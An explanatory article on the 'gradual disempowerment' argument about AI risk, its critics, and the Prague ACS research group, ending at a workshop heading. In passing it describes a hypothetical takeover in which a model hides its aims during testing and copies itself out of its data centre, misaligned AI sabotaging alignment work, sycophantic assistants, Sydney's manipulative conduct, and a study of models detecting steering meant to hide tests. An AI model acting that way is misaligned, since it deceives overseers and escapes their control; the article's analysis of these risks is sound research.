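# Research groups formed around gradual disempowerment since 2025

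## The gradual disempowerment argument and how it differs from other AI risks

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument under that name in January 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI will come to outcompete people in almost every role that keeps a society running, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship, and that firms and governments that keep people in those roles will lose ground to rivals that don't. Humanity could permanently lose its say in its own future even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

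The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings, accepted a shorter version for its July 2025 proceedings under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It was accepted as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. Reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but their acceptance does not make the forecast more likely to be right.

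*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) names four organizations "working on (or at least noting)" the risk. The Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague includes one of the gradual disempowerment paper's two lead authors. The AI Objectives Institute includes a co-author and runs a stream of work on the subject. The other two, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, are listed for a few lines each about people growing dependent on machines.

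People worried about gradual disempowerment before it had that name. One precursor Collins lists is Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, in which human reasoning slowly becomes unable to compete with AI. Collins also points to a 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that includes "diffusion of responsibility" among its types of risk. Kulveit and colleagues built their version around the question of why economies and governments serve people in the first place.

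In AI research, *alignment* normally means that an AI system does what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to societies, calling an economy, culture or state aligned to the degree that it encourages and produces what people want. *Explicit control* means the deliberate ways people steer institutions, such as voting, regulation and consumer choice. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, loyalty or attention. An *existential catastrophe* is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, whether through extinction or otherwise. A *structural risk* arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from malice by any one actor or a fault in any one system. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and *post-AGI*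 describes the period after it exists.

### The argument in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues rest their case on six claims, which in plainer words run as follows.

1. Societies depend on large systems, such as governments and economies, which respond to what people do and which shape the future. These systems mostly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: explicit control and implicit alignment. People easily overlook implicit alignment, because no society has ever been without it.
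3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both explicit control and implicit alignment weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which widens the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others.
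6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up disempowered: unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. In the extreme they could not secure even their own survival. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The first two premises describe the present, and the paper's critics mostly don't dispute them. Premise 3 is harder to defend because it combines two claims. The first is that implicit alignment weakens once institutions stop needing people, which is close to true by definition. The second is that explicit control weakens too. Inferring this from the first claim requires an explanation of why votes and laws depend on people's economic usefulness, since a parliament can pass a law whether or not its voters have jobs.

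The list omits the claim, made in the paper's summary, that anyone who resists the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to someone who does not. The whole argument depends on this claim, because without it a society that disliked where the six premises lead could choose a different course. Most of the objections below dispute either this claim or the step in premise 6 from "most people lose influence" to "everyone does".

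### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Implicit alignment is easiest to see in a government's accounts. In a hypothetical country that produces 100 units a year, workers receive 60 as wages, firms keep 40 as profit, and the state taxes both at 30 percent, which gives it revenue of 30. If an epidemic, mass emigration or a general strike removes a tenth of the workforce, wages fall by 6 and profits fall by about 4, because machines stand idle without people to run them. The state loses 3 units, a tenth of its revenue. So even a finance minister who doesn't care about the public has good reason to pay for hospitals and schools, and to settle with the strikers.

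Later in the same example, AI does nearly all the country's work. Output has tripled to 300, with 6 going to wages and 294 to profits. At the same tax rate, the state now collects 90. If a tenth of the remaining workers stay at home, the AI systems keep running and the state loses 0.18 units, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. The state's revenue has tripled, but its financial stake in the health, skill and goodwill of its people, as a share of that revenue, has shrunk by a factor of fifty.

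The government need not be cruel, and it may well spend its extra money on schools, but that spending no longer comes back through income tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. The same reasoning applies to soldiers, police and clerks. A ruler who relies on them has to consider that they might refuse an order, and AI that does their jobs removes that check.

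Explicit control remains, through elections and courts, but it is unclear how long these would stay effective when the people who use them have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could by then give states unprecedented influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

Oil states are the closest thing to a real test of the argument, and the evidence from them is mixed. Several oil monarchies provide generously for citizens who have almost no political voice, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state's source of revenue can put pressure on its citizens' political influence, but good institutions can withstand that pressure for decades. Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because the state still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and drill, and there is no precedent for a state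 that has automated those jobs too.

### How the economy, culture and the state pull on one another

Suppose citizens of that country foresee this and demand a law that reserves certain jobs for people. The firms that profit from automation will lobby against it, and the minister will listen because those firms pay nearly all the taxes. They also have the money to shape public debate. If the law fails, they automate further, grow richer, and face weaker opposition next time. Kulveit and colleagues regard this loop as the main obstacle to resistance, because people might try to protect their economic position through the state and cultural attitudes, but economic power shapes both.

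In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) rejects much of the argument but calls its point about culture great. Until now, cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive, because a group whose beliefs led people to stop working or eating would lose out to its neighbours. Once AI does the productive work, that limit disappears, and ideas that harm the people who hold them can spread without ruining the economy.

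An economy, a culture and a state that influence one another could stabilize one another if they start out in decent shape. For example, prosperous citizens pay for honest news, which leads to sensible votes, which protect prosperity. The three begin to weaken one another only if something outside disrupts them first. In the paper, that disruption is the replacement of people by AI under competitive pressure, so the argument depends heavily on how strong that pressure is.

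Disempowerment can be *relative*, meaning that people's share of influence falls compared with that of AI systems and the institutions those systems run, or *absolute*, meaning that people can get and do less than before. Either can happen without the other. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, a beginners' introduction from an organization that runs AI courses, opens with an example of relative disempowerment. A visitor to the year 2040 finds abundant money, entertainment for every whim and charming AI companions, but slowly realizes that nobody has any power to do anything in the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates absolute disempowerment with a flowchart, based on the disempowerment scenario, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford the basic means of survival.

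The two cases call for different remedies. The advice accompanying the flowchart is to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people's social and economic needs are met, which would not help the visitor to 2040, whose needs are already met. Kulveit and colleagues connect the two cases through resources. Human flourishing takes a large amount of resources by global standards, and a population without influence cannot defend its claim to the land and energy it lives on. People would then stay comfortable only as long as that suited whoever or whatever held power. The argument that extinction is possible depends on this last step. If people lost influence but stayed comfortable, that would be a catastrophe only for those who value self-government for its own sake or think humanity's potential requires it.

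### Three neighbouring risks

Takeover by misaligned AI and gradual disempowerment can each happen without the other. In a sudden takeover, a company's most advanced model might hide its aims during testing, copy itself out of the data centre and control the power grid and the banks within a week, even though the country had needed its workers, soldiers and voters as much as ever the day before. Under gradual disempowerment, every AI system might do what its bank, ministry or newspaper asks and deceive no one, but after thirty years elections could change nothing important because no elected person understands or directs what the ministries do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread across many agents and without a single defining event. The two risks can also reinforce each other, since a society that has already handed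 its grid and its army to machines is easier to seize.

**Extreme power concentration** means that a small group of people uses AI to gain durable control over everyone else. A general who carries out a coup with autonomous drones and then rules for life has concentrated power abruptly and on purpose, and at least one person still has plenty of influence. At the other extreme, shareholders, ministers and chief executives all sign documents they can no longer follow, and no human faction gains from what the others lose. In an intermediate case that is hard to classify, a narrow class of owners stays in charge while markets and automation strip everyone else of influence without anyone plotting it. Davidson finds this the most convincing version of the gradual disempowerment story and counts the result as concentration of power, though it comes about differently from a coup. It doesn't meet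 the definition in the ICML paper, which concerns "the permanent disempowerment of humanity", because some people keep control, but the distinction would matter little to nearly everyone living in that situation.

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence, which can occur with or without mass unemployment. AI could put half of a country's office workers out of a job, yet those workers could still help elect a government that taxes the AI companies, pays a decent income and answers to parliament. Human influence would then remain intact despite mass unemployment. Alternatively, the law might require a human signature on every loan, criminal sentence and medical treatment, so that everyone has a job. The signatories might still approve whatever the AI recommends because they cannot check it and would fall behind if they tried. Job statistics alone would not reveal this loss of influence.

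Some writers also group the argument with "accumulative" accounts of AI risk, such as a 2025 scenario by Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic shocks pile up until society collapses. A disempowered society, by contrast, might run very smoothly.

### AI that serves its user

The strongest objection is that AI that works as intended would help the people in power keep it. Davidson argues that a few dozen people run the dominant governments and the leading AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can have a truthful adviser of superhuman ability that warns them in good time when they are about to lose power, and they have every reason to listen. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, game theory suggests they could sustain a bargain even as rivals. Davidson cannot see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs would end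 up disempowered on this path, and guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. That estimate comes from what Davidson describes as rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper, so it is best read as opinion.

On Davidson's reading, the distinctive version of gradual disempowerment requires AI that is misaligned enough to misrepresent people's interests but not enough to seize power. That middle state may not last, because developers will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If those systems are fairly well aligned, each generation will make the next better aligned and the problem will fade. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the risk is ordinary AI takeover.

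Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment, because the systems could serve institutions without serving the people in them. A ministry's AI, if it works as intended, serves the ministry. If the minister arranged for it to serve him or her personally, that would be a private seizure of public power, and courts, colleagues and voters would fight it. AI systems are therefore more likely to be loyal to institutions, and an institution can thrive even if everyone in it merely approves what the machines decide. On this account, none of the machines is half-aligned, so the argument about unstable middle states does not apply.

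Honest advice also doesn't solve the problem of coordination. Truthful advisers may tell two states in an arms race that the race will end badly for both, but that stopping alone would be worse. More capable negotiators might find a treaty, but they might also find better ways to hold out, commit first or cheat, and any deal still has to divide the gains. It is an open question whether such bargains get easier or harder when every party becomes smarter at the same time, and this dispute probably depends on that question more than any other.

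Another possibility is that people will not want honest advice. Davidson tries to build the strongest version of this argument by imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for sale. Customers increasingly choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority, because they either dislike the AI business and start fewer companies, or join it and adjust their beliefs to feel better about it. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected, but still weaker than the case for worrying about power grabs.

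The objection that most directly threatens groups devoted to gradual disempowerment is that truthful, loyal AI would be enough to prevent it. If that were true, the groups would have little reason to exist, because ordinary alignment research would solve their problem and people who study coups and oligarchy would handle whatever was left.

In a related objection about values, Davidson argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over decisions might itself be a grave mistake. Collins is sympathetic, having argued for years that machines should make more decisions, citing research since the 1950s in which statistical prediction beats human judgement in some fields. But competition could extend this process until people have no part in decisions, and Collins expects that to end badly. The two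 views are compatible because some delegation can be reversed. A hospital that lets software read its scans can go back to radiologists as long as it still employs some. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues is a catastrophe because the handover is irreversible. Accepting Davidson's point would shift research from keeping people in their roles to keeping delegation reversible.

### Owners who keep their capital

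People could lose their wages without losing their income. When human work stops paying, as Davidson points out, income flows to capital, and people own the capital. If AI systems did begin to earn wages of their own, the supply of digital workers would grow until each earned little more than its running costs, because anyone can build more computers. If their wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at over 50 percent and give people the proceeds. Competition doesn't force owners to give up ownership either, because an investor who lets AI manage a fortune without supervision competes just as well as an AI system that owns the fortune outright.

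Davidson argues that people with money would also have cultural influence, because even if AI produces most films, songs and news, paying customers decide which succeed. He expects people who fall for addictive products to do visibly badly and lose status, and others to copy those who flourish.

There are two good replies about property. The first is that ownership is a claim enforced by a state, and the state in the example above has lost its financial reason to care about most claimants. Wages used to limit the damage, since workers who lose their savings, unlike pensioners, can still earn next month's rent. The second is that people can hold title to something without controlling it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how much it takes or how the government spends it. On culture, the weak point is the assumption that demand is independent of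 what gets produced. What people watch and read helps form their tastes, so a flood of machine-made culture can change demand as well as supply.

The objection still seriously weakens premise 6. It is hard to explain how the largest shareholders of the AI economy would lose everything while the machines follow instructions, and the examples from the British constitution do not explain it. But the objection offers little reassurance to anyone else. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that the same dynamics "strongly point towards significant concentration of economic power". So if owners keep their influence, the problem becomes extreme power concentration, which still needs research. Researchers who guard against coups look for conspirators, or for an AI system secretly loyal to one person. A slow oligarchy has no conspirators to find, so the useful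 questions would be who owns what, which rights come with ownership, and what gives a government reason to listen to people who own nothing.

### Voters and states that fight back

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because pressure in each system spills into the others and weakens whichever one people try to use as a defence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this account far too simple. Jedlička finds that in both the paper and Kasirzadeh's scenario, feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the habit of treating technical progress as the force that drives society,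 and to a reliance on systems theory, a school of social thought long criticised for neglecting agency and conflict.

The mechanisms that Jedlička wants to add are familiar from sociology. People act on their interpretation of a situation even when it is wrong, so depositors who wrongly believe their bank is failing can make it fail. A widespread fear of losing control to AI could likewise change events before the loss occurs. Movements form and their opponents organize in turn, political regimes adopt the technology at different speeds, and early choices lock in later ones. Some people grow attached to AI systems, while others resist because they feel pushed, which psychologists call reactance. Together, these could bend, reverse or break the scenario's smooth curve. Jedlička calls the sharpest outcome a "social singularity", a rupture in society caused by the mere expectation of advanced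 AI.

The criticism is fair as a description of the paper's loops, but slightly unfair to the paper as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance and gives a reason for expecting it to fail, but it does not weigh that resistance against the pressure to compete. Davidson similarly complains that the discussion is too abstract to show how strong this pressure is compared with human wealth, formal office and good advice. The British kings' decline into a ceremonial role also supports Jedlička, because everyone concerned could see that a struggle over power was going on. One king was executed in 1649 and another was deposed in 1688.

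Jedlička's own case has gaps. Jedlička describes the historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, and they don't show that resistance usually wins. Some of the mechanisms, such as attachment to AI companions and lock-in, would speed up disempowerment. The alternative isn't reassuring either, since Jedlička expects that the most consequential disruptions may come from social conflict over AI.

Davidson argues that work on takeover and coup risks is urgent because it may be too late to respond by the time either is visible. Gradual disempowerment, in Davidson's view, will happen in stages, and people will understand it far better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them, which "suggests punting work on this". But waiting is safe only if people become alarmed while they still have leverage. In the tax example, citizens lose leverage as their wages fall, and the contented inhabitants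 of BlueDot's 2040 had no complaint that would have made them protest while a strike could still hurt anyone.

A research group could accept these criticisms and continue its work. It would hire historians and sociologists, study when countermovements succeed, and look for signs that people are losing the ability to respond. Its work would be unnecessary only if societies reliably corrected themselves in time, a much stronger claim that neither critic makes.

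### Institutions that change slowly

Another school of thought expects AI to have enormous effects, but slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but are still "normal" technologies by the essay's definition. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan keep the core of that view but expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations can change than on what the models can do. They note, for example, that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

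Kapoor and colleagues direct this argument at people who believe that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle, a belief that gradual disempowerment does not require. Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in capabilities, and their concern would still apply to a handover that took forty years. A slow pace gives people time to see the process and respond, which strengthens the case for waiting but does not change the incentives.

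Many of the bottlenecks are people whose labour or consent a process still requires, such as the doctors who run a trial, the regulator who can refuse a licence, or the professional body that sets a standard. In the 2025 paper's terms, each is a small piece of implicit alignment or explicit control. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, but they also want to reform them and clear bottlenecks that stand in the way of benefits, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulation. Patients would gain from faster trials, but some of the reforms that deliver them would also remove a point at which a person could say no. Whether a given bottleneck is a nuisance or a safeguard has to be decided case by case, and a slow pace does not settle the question.

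Researchers who accept this objection would continue the work, but spend less effort on a coming loss of control and more on which institutions hold up, where adoption stalls and what people give up when adoption speeds up again. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own worldview and announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to act on it. STABL plans to measure how AI spreads, study labour market disruption and propose ways to revitalize institutions.

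## The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague

The Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group is a small team at Charles University in Prague. It studies situations in which people, institutions and AI systems all hold some power and have different goals. Jan Kulveit runs the group and was one of two lead authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The group introduced itself in a 2022 post, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which names Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak as its core and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as its first collaborators. Kulveit is a physicist. The profile *Jan Kulveit* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his doctorate from Charles University, his fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his work advising the World Health Organization and the Czech government during the covid pandemic. Gavenčiak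 came from theoretical computer science and game theory, and had worked at ETH Zurich and Google.

The founders built the group with an academic half and a nonprofit half. The academic half belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute where statistical physicists work alongside evolutionary biologists and cultural anthropologists. The nonprofit can pay competitive salaries, and donations reach the group through the Czech charity Epistea. The founders wanted academic critics nearby, and they wanted young researchers to be able to work on AI safety without ruining their academic careers, so students can write a master's or doctoral thesis with the group.

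### An alignment problem at every boundary

The group's founding idea starts from the *alignment interface*, the announcement's term for the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between a person and an AI assistant, a citizen and a state, or an AI company and its regulator. Each boundary has its own alignment problem, because each side wants the other to serve its goals.

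Most research addresses only one boundary. Researchers typically try to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume that this AI will then sort out politics. This division of labour is sensible if the problems are independent or nearly so. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly, giving as one example an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people.

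Suppose a company builds such an assistant and solves the problem between assistant and user, so that people rightly trust it. Millions of them start asking it which party's tax plan would suit them. The company gains influence over voters, and the regulator who used to supervise a software firm now has to supervise something closer to a national broadcaster. Politicians begin to care what the assistant tells people and press the company to change it. The boundaries between citizen and state and between company and regulator have both moved, although nobody changed them directly, and the pressure on the company may undo the original solution.

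Aligning even one AI with one person is harder than it seems, because people have conflicting wants. The announcement illustrates this with a toy model in which a person, H, consists of several parts with different wants and a rule for combining them, such as a vote. An alignment procedure takes H and produces an AI that is supposed to serve H. If one part of H wants to finish a thesis and another wants to watch television, the result depends on whether the AI follows the more insistent part, the majority or a compromise, and alignment proposals often leave that choice implicit. An AI that succeeds could also acquire a reason to make its user more consistent, since consistent people are easier to serve. The announcement calls such pressure on people potentially dangerous.

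In Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview from May 2024, Kulveit uses the example of Sydney, the early Microsoft chatbot that urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. He doesn't dispute the common view that Sydney was plainly misaligned, but points out that the journalist presumably wanted a juicy story and got one. One can find some human wish behind almost anything a chatbot does, so calling a chatbot "aligned" means little until someone specifies how to settle conflicts among those wishes.

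One commenter under the announcement objected that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. On that view, a group that also studies politics and institutions is working on the easy problems while the hard one kills everyone. The commenter may be right about the difficulty, but that wouldn't refute the group's claim, because the hardest problem can still depend on the easier ones. For example, how long a lab has to get the technical work right depends on its rivals and regulators. The comment is a stronger objection to the hope of studying all the boundaries with one set of tools. The commenter argues that the skills needed to stop an employee from selling the lab's code have nothing in common with those needed to build a safe AGI. If the boundaries differ that much, a general theory might not help with any of them.

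### Agents made of other agents

The group's most ambitious project is a general theory of *hierarchical agency*, the study of agents made of other agents, such as a firm made of employees, and of how the goals at each level relate. Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which it is useful to treat something as an agent if talking about its goals and beliefs gives a short and accurate description of how it behaves. A cat chasing a mouse passes this test, as does each shopper in a mall, but the crowd of shoppers probably doesn't.

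An insurance company with a hundred claims handlers, for example, is easiest to predict by assuming it aims to pay out less than it takes in. The handlers have their own aims, such as earning a decent salary, finishing early on Friday, and not cheating a widow out of her husband's policy. Game theory works well for the company's dealings with a rival insurer, or one handler's dealings with a colleague, but much less well for the company's dealings with its own handlers. The company uses bonuses and training to try to make the handlers care about its margins. The handlers influence the company's aims too, because when staff balk at a harsh new rule, the company often ends up with a milder one.

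Suppose a company with a hundred desks gives ninety of them to AI agents, which do what the managers ask. From outside, the company appears to have the same aim and to pursue it better. But most of the people who used to make that aim more lenient have gone, and the ten who remain must keep up with agents that never balk. The relationship between the company and its people has changed even though no AI has lied or disobeyed, and Kulveit complains that researchers have no good mathematics for describing this change.

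The problem gets worse if the company trains its last ten handlers until they want exactly what it wants. An economist comparing everyone's preferences would then find no conflict. Kulveit makes the same point about cults, whose members approve of what they do and share the group's goals, but seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. A useful theory must be able to describe that loss. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an essay written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit sets three requirements.

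1. The whole and its parts must be the same kind of mathematical object. The theory should work at any scale, so that a company can be a part of something larger in the same way that a handler is a part of the company.
2. The theory must be rich enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and wholes that gain agency at their parts' expense.
3. The objects must be agents, with something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. "The company wants its staff to be more loyal" should be a statement one can write down.

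Several existing theories meet some of these requirements. Social choice theory describes how the handlers' votes add up to a pay deal, but a pay deal isn't an agent, so it can't want anything from the people who voted for it. In models of markets and traders, influence runs both ways, but only through prices and bids, whereas handlers also talk, advise and sabotage. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant for separating an agent from its environment, don't represent goals. Kulveit is most hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of making predictions come true. It describes every level in terms of beliefs, though he compares its state now to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, with many rival formulations and no tidy textbook version.

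The goal, as Kulveit describes it, would be a formal account of something like kindness, in which a whole treats its parts well and their values change in ways people would consider fair. He likens the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood bits of strategy and few people suspected that mathematics could unite them. He told Filan that the project was "a bit of a moonshot" and that the group had not yet reached its goal. Six months later, *Hierarchical Agency* offered requirements and analogies but no equations, and it ended with "To be continued". Kulveit chose the dialogue format after several attempts at an ordinary introduction never got past drafts. He admits in a footnote that the work is so far from mainstream AI safety that funders find it incomprehensible.

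A reviewer of Kulveit's essay was "not entirely sold" on the importance of the hierarchical frame, but agreed that somebody should work out when a group of agents counts as a single agent. The reviewer offered a toy answer, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice available. In the example, two people each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each may have a good reason, such as fearing that the other will anticipate a fixed choice. Each person therefore shows intent, but the pair does not, because whatever goal they shared, some fixed pair of choices would do at least as well as two coin flips. If both choose heads or tails outright, the pair shows intent too.

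That is more mathematics than the essay contains, and it gives a precise answer to when a group is an agent. It doesn't yet describe an insurer that wants more loyal staff, which is the part Kulveit cares about. Another reviewer preferred the word "coalitional" because a theory whose three layers have different functions would be hierarchical but still fail the first requirement.

A commenter on the essay doubted that a formula was the right goal. Economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects and combine many tools to understand the whole, and the commenter worried that AI safety's culture favours formal methods too much. Kulveit replied that the problem differs from ordinary psychology because a precise specification of how values should change would hold up better as AI grows more intelligent. If so, that is a good reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't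 make the theory more likely to exist.

### From the theory to the 2025 paper

The gradual disempowerment argument grew out of this work, and its beginnings are visible in the 2022 announcement. In a footnote, the group noted that companies, states and other collective agents often have more power than individual people, and that this may well continue as they come to run on machines instead of humans. The group also proposed to study ecosystems of AI services in which no single system could take over, and to ask what patterns might emerge there and start pursuing their own goals.

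By May 2024 Kulveit had worked out most of the mechanism. He told Filan that companies and states might gradually move their thinking from human brains to AI and keep acting as agents while the people in them lost power. He also described what the paper would call implicit alignment, warning that "we will lose this niceness by default" if human brains become less useful. He already made the comparison with oil states, and when Filan raised Norway as an exception, he said he still expected a correlation across countries.

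Kulveit and colleagues turned this into the paper eight months later. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and agency alive within systems that combine people and AI. This is close to the 2022 programme under a new name. Their argument relies on taxes, wages, lobbying and elections rather than the missing mathematics, so it would hold even if nobody ever found a theory of hierarchical agency. The attention the paper received is also no evidence that anyone is close to finding such a theory.

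### Six authors and seven affiliations

On the paper's first page the six authors list seven affiliations.

| Author | Affiliation in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit (joint lead) | ACS, Charles University |
| Raymond Douglas (joint lead) | Telic Research |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder; ACS |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute; Metaculus, a forecasting platform |
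| David Krueger | Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and the University of Montreal |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto |

Only Kulveit listed ACS as his sole affiliation. Ammann had been the group's half-time research manager, but by 2024 was a research affiliate and worked mainly elsewhere. Four of the six had no listed tie to Prague, though they had older intellectual ties to the group's ideas. In 2022 the founders had described work by Andrew Critch and Krueger on interactions among many AI systems and many people as among the closest to their own approach.

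A network of researchers produced the paper, and ACS supplied one of the lead authors and much of the theory. The network continued after publication. In the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, one of the authors describes how they all kept looking out for warning signs, and reports on Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. By February 2026, Douglas also listed ACS as his affiliation, so both lead authors were in the same group.

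### What the group works on now

In 2024 Kulveit named four collaborators, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Ammann, and admitted that they were "slightly overstretched". They spent most of their time on a theory of how agents with limited reasoning power interact, and on experiments in which language models negotiate with one another, for example over the sale of a car. A buyer's AI should help the buyer, but it shouldn't obey a seller's AI that tells it the deal is too good to miss.

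The group then tried to grow, and in *ACS is hiring* (2025) Kulveit advertised three roles in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, with contracts of one to two years and pay of $80,000 to $300,000. One was a fellowship in gradual disempowerment, open to work in economic modelling, theory or history. The other two were mainly about what the group calls AI psychology, which covers how language models see themselves, how they behave in groups and how ideologies spread between them.

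The group's recent papers have a similar emphasis. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and two colleagues, all at ACS, tested whether a language model can detect tampering with its internal activity. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. While the model processed the first part of a conversation, they added a pattern of numbers to its internal activity that normally pushes it towards a concept such as love or death. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept.

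When asked plainly, the model almost always denied it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2 percent without tampering and 0.3 percent with it. When the question came with a text explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability rose to 0.8 percent without tampering and 39.9 percent with it. With the best of the 24 prompt combinations tested, the model could also pick some of the planted concepts from a list of nine. It recognized programming nearly every time but never recognized cats or bread.

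The paper uses "introspection" in a narrow sense, and its control experiments justify this caution. Tampering also changed the model's answers to tricky factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. On a larger model from Meta, the explanatory text had the opposite effect and cut accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. The result still matters for safety testing because some researchers propose adjusting a model's internal activity so that it can't tell it is being tested, and a model that can detect the adjustment might recognize the test anyway. This problem lies at the boundary between developers and a single AI, which the 2022 commenter had accused the group of neglecting.

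Kulveit has also written about AI identity. He argues that people approach an AI with assumptions about what kind of being it is, and that the AI learns to match those assumptions, which then appear to be confirmed.

Other work relates to both subjects. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Gavenčiak, Böhm, Kulveit and others, reports that language models tend to prefer text written by language models, which could put human workers at a disadvantage. ACS also worked with Anthropic and the University of Toronto to study how conversations with AI assistants can weaken people's judgement. Overall, the group appears to do more research on the behaviour of language models than on gradual disempowerment.

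### Outside opinions of the group

The most favourable assessment comes from Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a widely read blog on AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, he gives ACS his top confidence rating and writes that letting it run short of money would be "an obvious mistake". He had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the group's backers, on its grants and ranked ACS "very highly".

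There are reasons to discount that praise somewhat. Mowshowitz warns that there wasn't time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and that the ratings rely heavily on rules of thumb. The guide leaves out organizations Mowshowitz considers poor choices, and seven of the ten in the same category as ACS got the top rating. Mowshowitz also cites *Gradual Disempowerment* as a reason for thinking better of ACS than the year before, but four people from outside the group helped write that paper.

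Kulveit himself recommends the group more boldly in the hiring post, claiming that it forecasts better than typical superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. He mentions some evidence for this but doesn't present it. He also claims that the group understood several important AI techniques before they became public knowledge. Outsiders can't easily check that, because the group generally doesn't publish ideas that would mainly make AI more capable.

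The group's experiments are easier to check. *AI-AI Bias* drew a published letter, and its authors replied. They had also put their code and results online, so outsiders could reanalyse them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed them and found no detectable sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. This narrows the original finding without overturning it, since the models seem to share a taste for machine-written text in general.

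Jedlička's complaint that the 2025 paper neglects conflict and human agency also points to a weakness in the group. Kulveit and colleagues write that tackling the risk will probably require economics, political science, sociology and anthropology. Yet in 2024 Kulveit described ACS as a place for physics, mathematics, complex systems and machine learning, and gave legal systems as an example of what it would leave to others. Its host institute has anthropologists, and the 2025 fellowship was open to historians. But the papers ACS's own staff have produced since then are mostly about language models, where its founders' training is most useful.

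## The workshops and the organizations that took up the subject

Several of the 2025 paper's authors have used a series of workshops on the world after AGI to try to bring in social scientists, whom the Prague group mostly lacks. The workshops took place in July 2025, December 2025 and May 2026.

### Vancouver, July 2025

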